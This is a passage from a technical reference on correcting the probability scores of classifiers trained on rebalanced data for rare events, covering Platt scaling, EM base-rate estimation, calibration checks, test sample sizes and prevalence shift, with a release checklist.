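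The ranking was similar on real data. Phelps and colleagues took data in which 7% of the cases were one type of forest cover, discarded nine tenths of the other cases, and trained a neural network to recognise that type. Both log-odds versions of Platt scaling did best, followed by the odds formula, isotonic regression and Platt scaling on raw scores. They recommend comparing several corrections on one's own data and keeping a separate set of cases for the final test, because the best correction's result on the data used to choose it will overstate how well it works.

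### Repairing SMOTE and undersampling

Liu measured how much different kinds of rebalancing harm calibration and how well recalibration repairs it. Liu trained a random forest and a gradient-boosting model on each of five datasets, which cover diabetes, credit, speech sounds, income and yeast genes. Liu repeated everything with ten random seeds and tested the models on unseen cases in natural proportions. The table gives the expected calibration error, averaged over both models.

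| Dataset | Common cases per rare case | Untreated | SMOTE | Undersampling | SMOTE, then Platt | SMOTE, then isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.9 | 0.108 | 0.123 | 0.151 | 0.039 | 0.050 |
| Credit | 2.3 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.043 |
| Speech sounds | 2.4 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.079 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Income | 3.2 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.123 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Yeast genes | 70 | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.395 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
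| Average | | 0.052 | 0.061 | 0.186 | 0.021 | 0.025 |

Platt scaling cut the average error of the SMOTE models by about two thirds, to well below that of the untreated models. Weighting the loss instead of changing the data added little error even before correction, with an average error of 0.058.

These figures don't show that SMOTE followed by Platt scaling is better than leaving the data alone. Gradient boosting was poorly calibrated before any rebalancing, with an error of 0.082 against 0.023 for the random forest. Platt scaling would probably have helped the untreated models too, but Liu didn't try it on them. SMOTE raised the AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867, but after Platt scaling it was 0.848, partly because the datasets were small and Liu had to hold back 30% of the training data to fit the correction.

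The odds formula did not correct the scores of models trained with SMOTE. With gradient boosting, it raised the average error from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.026. Liu suggests that SMOTE's interpolated cases break the formula's assumption that each class looks the same as it did before resampling, but calls this an intuitive hypothesis and leaves a formal analysis to later work.

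On the income data, undersampling to an even mix raised the calibration error to 0.123, but gradient boosting with SMOTE had an error of only 0.035. The SMOTE model had evidently not learned the even mix's base rate, so its scores needed little correction. Correcting them anyway, by dividing the odds by 3.2, raised the error to 0.082. One likely reason the model did not learn that base rate is that nearly all of the 97 columns are yes-or-no answers, coded as 1 or 0. SMOTE's interpolation produces values such as 0.4, which no real person has, so a tree can separate the synthetic people from the real ones and leave its predictions for real people almost unchanged.

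Liu blames the worst result, an error of 0.395 on the yeast genes, mainly on the small training set. Only 34 of the 2,417 genes belong to the rare class, so an even mix leaves about 50 genes to learn from. Liu trained a random forest on another balanced sample of that size and got nearly the same error, 0.397. Size does matter here, because a model with 116 columns and about 50 examples can learn very little, so most of its scores stay near the training average of 50%. With thousands of balanced examples, it might have learned to score most ordinary genes close to zero.

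But the second sample was also half rare genes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its size from that of its mix. A model that learned just as little from natural data would give every gene a probability near 1.4%, and its calibration error would be close to zero. The error of 0.395 implies that the average score was about 0.41. If every score were 0.41, dividing the odds by 70 would turn it into about 1%, close to the true 1.4%. Training on only 50 examples stopped the model from telling the genes apart, which no correction can fix, and the even mix determined how wrong its probabilities were.

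Four of Liu's five datasets have at most 3.2 common cases for each rare one, and the fifth has only 34 rare cases in total. The results therefore provide little evidence about dangers that occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE models, so the evidence that Platt scaling works after undersampling comes from Phelps and colleagues.

### Estimating an unknown base rate

Labels for new cases can arrive months late or not at all. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed how to estimate the base rate from the model's scores alone. The idea is that a population with more danger in it produces more high scores. Their method is a form of *expectation-maximisation* (EM), which repeats two steps:

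1. Correct every score with the odds formula, using the current guess at the base rate.
2. Average the corrected probabilities, and make that average the new guess.

Suppose a model trained on an even mix gives 180 of 1,000 unlabelled scenes a score of 0.9 and the other 820 a score of 0.1. The first guess is the training rate, 50%, so the scores need no correction in the first round. Their average is (180 × 0.9 + 820 × 0.1)/1,000, or 24.4%.

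| Round | Base rate assumed | A score of 0.9 becomes | A score of 0.1 becomes | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 10% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 74.4% | 3.5% | 16.2% |
| 3 | 16.2% | 63.6% | 2.1% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 13.2% | 57.7% | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| Last | 10% | 50% | 1.2% | 10% |

At 10%, the average equals the guess and the process stops. It delivers the corrected probabilities along with the base rate.

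Saerens and colleagues compared EM with an older method that works from the number of alarms. If the developer knows the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate, the share of cases that set off an alarm reveals the base rate:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{share of alarms}-\text{false positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity}-\text{false positive rate}}$$

In the example, counting each score of 0.9 as an alarm gives (18% − 10%)/(90% − 10%), which is also 10%. The two methods can disagree when scores are more varied, because EM uses the size of each score, while the alarm method uses only whether it is above the threshold.

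Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on equal numbers of two artificial classes and tested it on data with other proportions. When the true rate was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the alarm method 18.1%. Correcting the scores with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true rate would have given. On three medical datasets with a true rate of 20%, the EM estimates lay between 18% and 25%. They tested no rate below 10%, and at 10% the EM estimate was already almost 50% too high.

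They also offer a test of whether the base rate has changed, based on how much better the new rate fits the scores than the old one. It detected the change in all 80 runs with a new mix and raised no false alarms in the ten runs where the mix stayed the same. The test is useful because an unnecessary correction slightly lowered accuracy.

EM relies on accurate scores, and modern neural networks are often overconfident. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, therefore recalibrate before they run EM. With two classes, their method works as follows:

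1. Apply Platt scaling on held-out labelled cases from the original population.
2. Average the recalibrated predictions for those cases, and use this average as the original base rate in place of the share of positive labels.
3. Run EM on the unlabelled cases from the new population.
4. Correct each prediction with the resulting base rate.

The second step keeps EM from estimating a change in the base rate where there is none. If 5% of the original cases are positive but the predictions average 6%, EM would estimate a rise even in a new population identical to the old one. Alexandari and colleagues also proved that the quantity EM maximises has no false peaks, so EM can't get stuck on a poor answer, as Saerens and colleagues had thought it might. On several image datasets, including retinal photographs, recalibration followed by EM beat two newer methods based on alarm counts.

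Skipping the recalibration can be harmful. In *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani found that EM improved the probabilities only when there were very few classes and the classifier was calibrated. Otherwise, it often failed to converge and made the probabilities worse.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents a newer approach that relies less on exact probabilities. It first counts how many of the model's most confident predictions fall in each class. It then goes through the remaining cases in order of confidence, correcting each with the current count and adding its most likely class to the tally. This method beat EM on two standard image collections. It looks less suitable for rare dangers, because it counts every case as entirely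 dangerous or entirely safe, and even the cases a model flags as a rare danger are usually safe.

None of these methods works well for very rare events. Take the detector from the first table in this reference, which catches 90% of hazards and wrongly flags 1% of safe scenes. At a base rate of 0.1%, it raises an alarm in 1.089% of scenes, and the formula above recovers the 0.1%. If its false positive rate is actually 1.1% but the formula still assumes 1%, the share of alarms rises to 1.189% and the estimated base rate more than doubles, to 0.21%. If the actual rate is 0.9%, the estimate is negative. More unlabelled data wouldn't help, because the error comes from the assumed false positive rate. For dangers this rare, a modest number of labelled cases or an outside source, such as accident statistics, is a safer basis for the estimate.

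### Why a low calibration error proves little

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, three models that give every case the same probability would have these calibration errors:

| Probability given to every case | Overstates the danger by a factor of | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0009 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.0099 |

The third model overstates the danger a hundredfold, yet its error is a fifth of the average for Liu's untreated models. The first model has a perfect result but can't tell cases apart. *TCE* (2023) points out that the scale of the usual calibration measures depends on how common the class is, so a small value can reflect good calibration or merely a rare event. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 may matter far more than the difference between 30% and 30.1%, although standard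 measures give the first difference no special weight.

Three other checks are more useful. The simplest is to add up the predicted probabilities and compare the total with the number of events that occurred. Over a million cases, the second model in the table predicts 1,000 events, but about 100 occur. Van Calster and colleagues express this as the ratio of observed to expected events, which is 0.1 here.

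A correct total can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model predicts 60 events among its 100 highest-scoring cases and 40 among all the others, when the real numbers are 10 and 90. Both totals are 100, but anyone who acts on the high scores will be wrong in 90 of those 100 cases. The developer should also compare predicted and actual events among just the cases above the alarm threshold. For a finer check, they can rank the cases by score and divide them into groups with equal numbers of predicted events, because groups with equal numbers of cases would put nearly every event in the highest-scoring group.

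The third check is precision at the real base rate. If the test set contains extra hazards, the developer can still measure sensitivity and the false positive rate on it, then put the real base rate into the precision formula. Once the system is running, people can measure precision directly by reviewing a random sample of alarms. If 8% of alarms are real, an estimate from 200 alarms will usually be within four percentage points of the true figure.

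None of these checks works if researchers rebalance the data before splitting off the test cases, a mistake that Intharah and colleagues found to be common. The test set then has the same even mix as the training set, so the model's inflated probabilities look well calibrated.

### How many natural cases a test needs

If an event occurs in 1 of every 10,000 cases, a developer needs 100,000 cases sampled at their real frequency to get ten events on average. The number varies by chance, so a sample of that size has only a 54% chance of containing ten or more. For a 95% chance, the developer needs about 157,000 cases.

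A test with ten events can expose a large error in the predicted rate but not a moderate one. If ten occur, the true average for a sample of that size could be anywhere from about 5 to 18, with 95% confidence. A model that predicted 100 events is clearly wrong, but one that predicted 15 might be right. Training on an even mix without correcting the scores usually produces a large error, which ten events can reveal. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, the developer needs around 100 events, or a million cases.

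Ten events give an even less precise estimate of sensitivity. A detector that catches nine of them has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but its true sensitivity could be as low as 56%.

Sometimes a test contains no events. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

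A developer who finds no events in 10,000 cases can say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The developer can't claim with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, because at exactly that rate a sample of this size would contain no events 37% of the time. That claim needs about 30,000 cases without an event. The same rule applies to false alarms among safe cases. The rule is too rough for very small samples, but the exact formula still works. For a detector that misses none of ten hazards, it gives an upper limit of 26% on the miss rate.

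The cases have to be independent. Thirty thousand video frames from one afternoon's drive show the same streets, weather and traffic, so they may amount to no more than a few hundred independent cases.

Labelling only part of the data saves work but makes misses hard to find. Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alarms in a million scenes, and people check all the alarms plus 10,000 random scenes from the rest. If they find no hazards among the 10,000, there could still be up to about 300 missed hazards in the scenes without alarms, by the rule of three. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the million scenes should contain only about 100 hazards, so the check reveals almost nothing about sensitivity. Sampling more heavily just below the alarm threshold helps if the developer records the sampling rates and applies importance weights. Staged or simulated hazards can also be used to measure sensitivity, but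 only for the kinds of hazard the developer thought to include.

### Base rates that vary by place, by user or over time

One correction may not suit everyone who uses a model. Suppose two hospitals of equal size share a model for a disease that affects 1% of patients at the first and 10% at the second. If a test result is ten times as common among sick patients as among healthy ones, a patient with that result has a 9% risk at the first hospital and a 53% risk at the second. A model calibrated on the combined data would estimate 37% at both. Its predicted total would match the number of cases across the two hospitals, but it would overstate the risk at the first and understate it at the second.

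*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) demonstrates such problems on 30 medical imaging tasks. It proposes estimating the local base rate at each new site, then recalibrating the model, resetting the decision rule, and finally validating the model with a measure that suits the local rate. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns the early detection of cancer in the oesophagus, lists season and the way a study selects its patients among the common causes of a changed base rate.

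A site with few events can adjust the intercept alone, since estimating one number takes less data than estimating a whole curve. But a clinic with no cases among 200 patients could still have a true rate of 1.5%, so it would do better to combine its figures with those of similar clinics. If it also uses a different scanner, its sick patients' scans will differ from those in the training data, and a new intercept won't be enough.

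A chatbot provider could likewise assume a lower rate of harmful requests from a security company's verified staff than from anonymous users. This works only if attackers can't easily join the trusted group. Claiming authorisation in the request isn't enough, because anyone can do that.

When the base rate drifts, the developer can rerun EM on recent cases. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) describes a version that updates its estimate as each new score arrives. But attackers change how they attack as well as how often, and every method that uses only unlabelled scores assumes that attacks still look the same.

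Suppose 1% of emails are phishing, and a filter catches 90% of them while flagging 1% of legitimate emails. The attackers then rewrite their messages so that the filter catches only 45%. The share of emails flagged falls from 1.89% to 1.44%, and the alarm formula puts the base rate at 0.5%, although it is still 1%. If the system corrects its scores to match, every email's score falls, fewer emails cross the threshold, and still more phishing gets through. A change in harmless behaviour can cause the opposite mistake. For example, unusual but legitimate purchases before a holiday can raise the estimated rate of fraud.

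The developer can detect a drop in sensitivity only with labelled cases. People need to check a random sample every week or month, including some cases with low scores, and the developer has to compare the results with reports of successful attacks. If sensitivity has dropped, the model needs to be trained on new examples, because adjusting its scores for a different base rate won't help it recognise the new attacks.

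### A checklist before release

| Check | Symptom if the developer gets it wrong |
|---|---|
| Record how cases entered the training set, with all sampling rates | The odds formula makes calibration worse |
| Split off the test cases before rebalancing | Excellent test results collapse on new data |
| Fit the recalibration on unseen cases in natural proportions | The model predicts far more events than occur |
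| Correct for the mix once, either during training or afterwards | The model predicts far fewer events than occur |
| Reset the alarm threshold after correcting the scores | The alarms almost stop |
| Calculate precision at the real base rate | Most alarms are real in testing and false in use |
| Check the high scores separately | The totals match, but few of the cases with high scores turn out positive |
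| Count the events in the test, not just the cases | Measured sensitivity swings widely between tests |
| Check each place and user group | One site gets too many false alarms while another misses cases |
| Keep labelling random cases, including low scores | Alarms become rarer while successful attacks increase |
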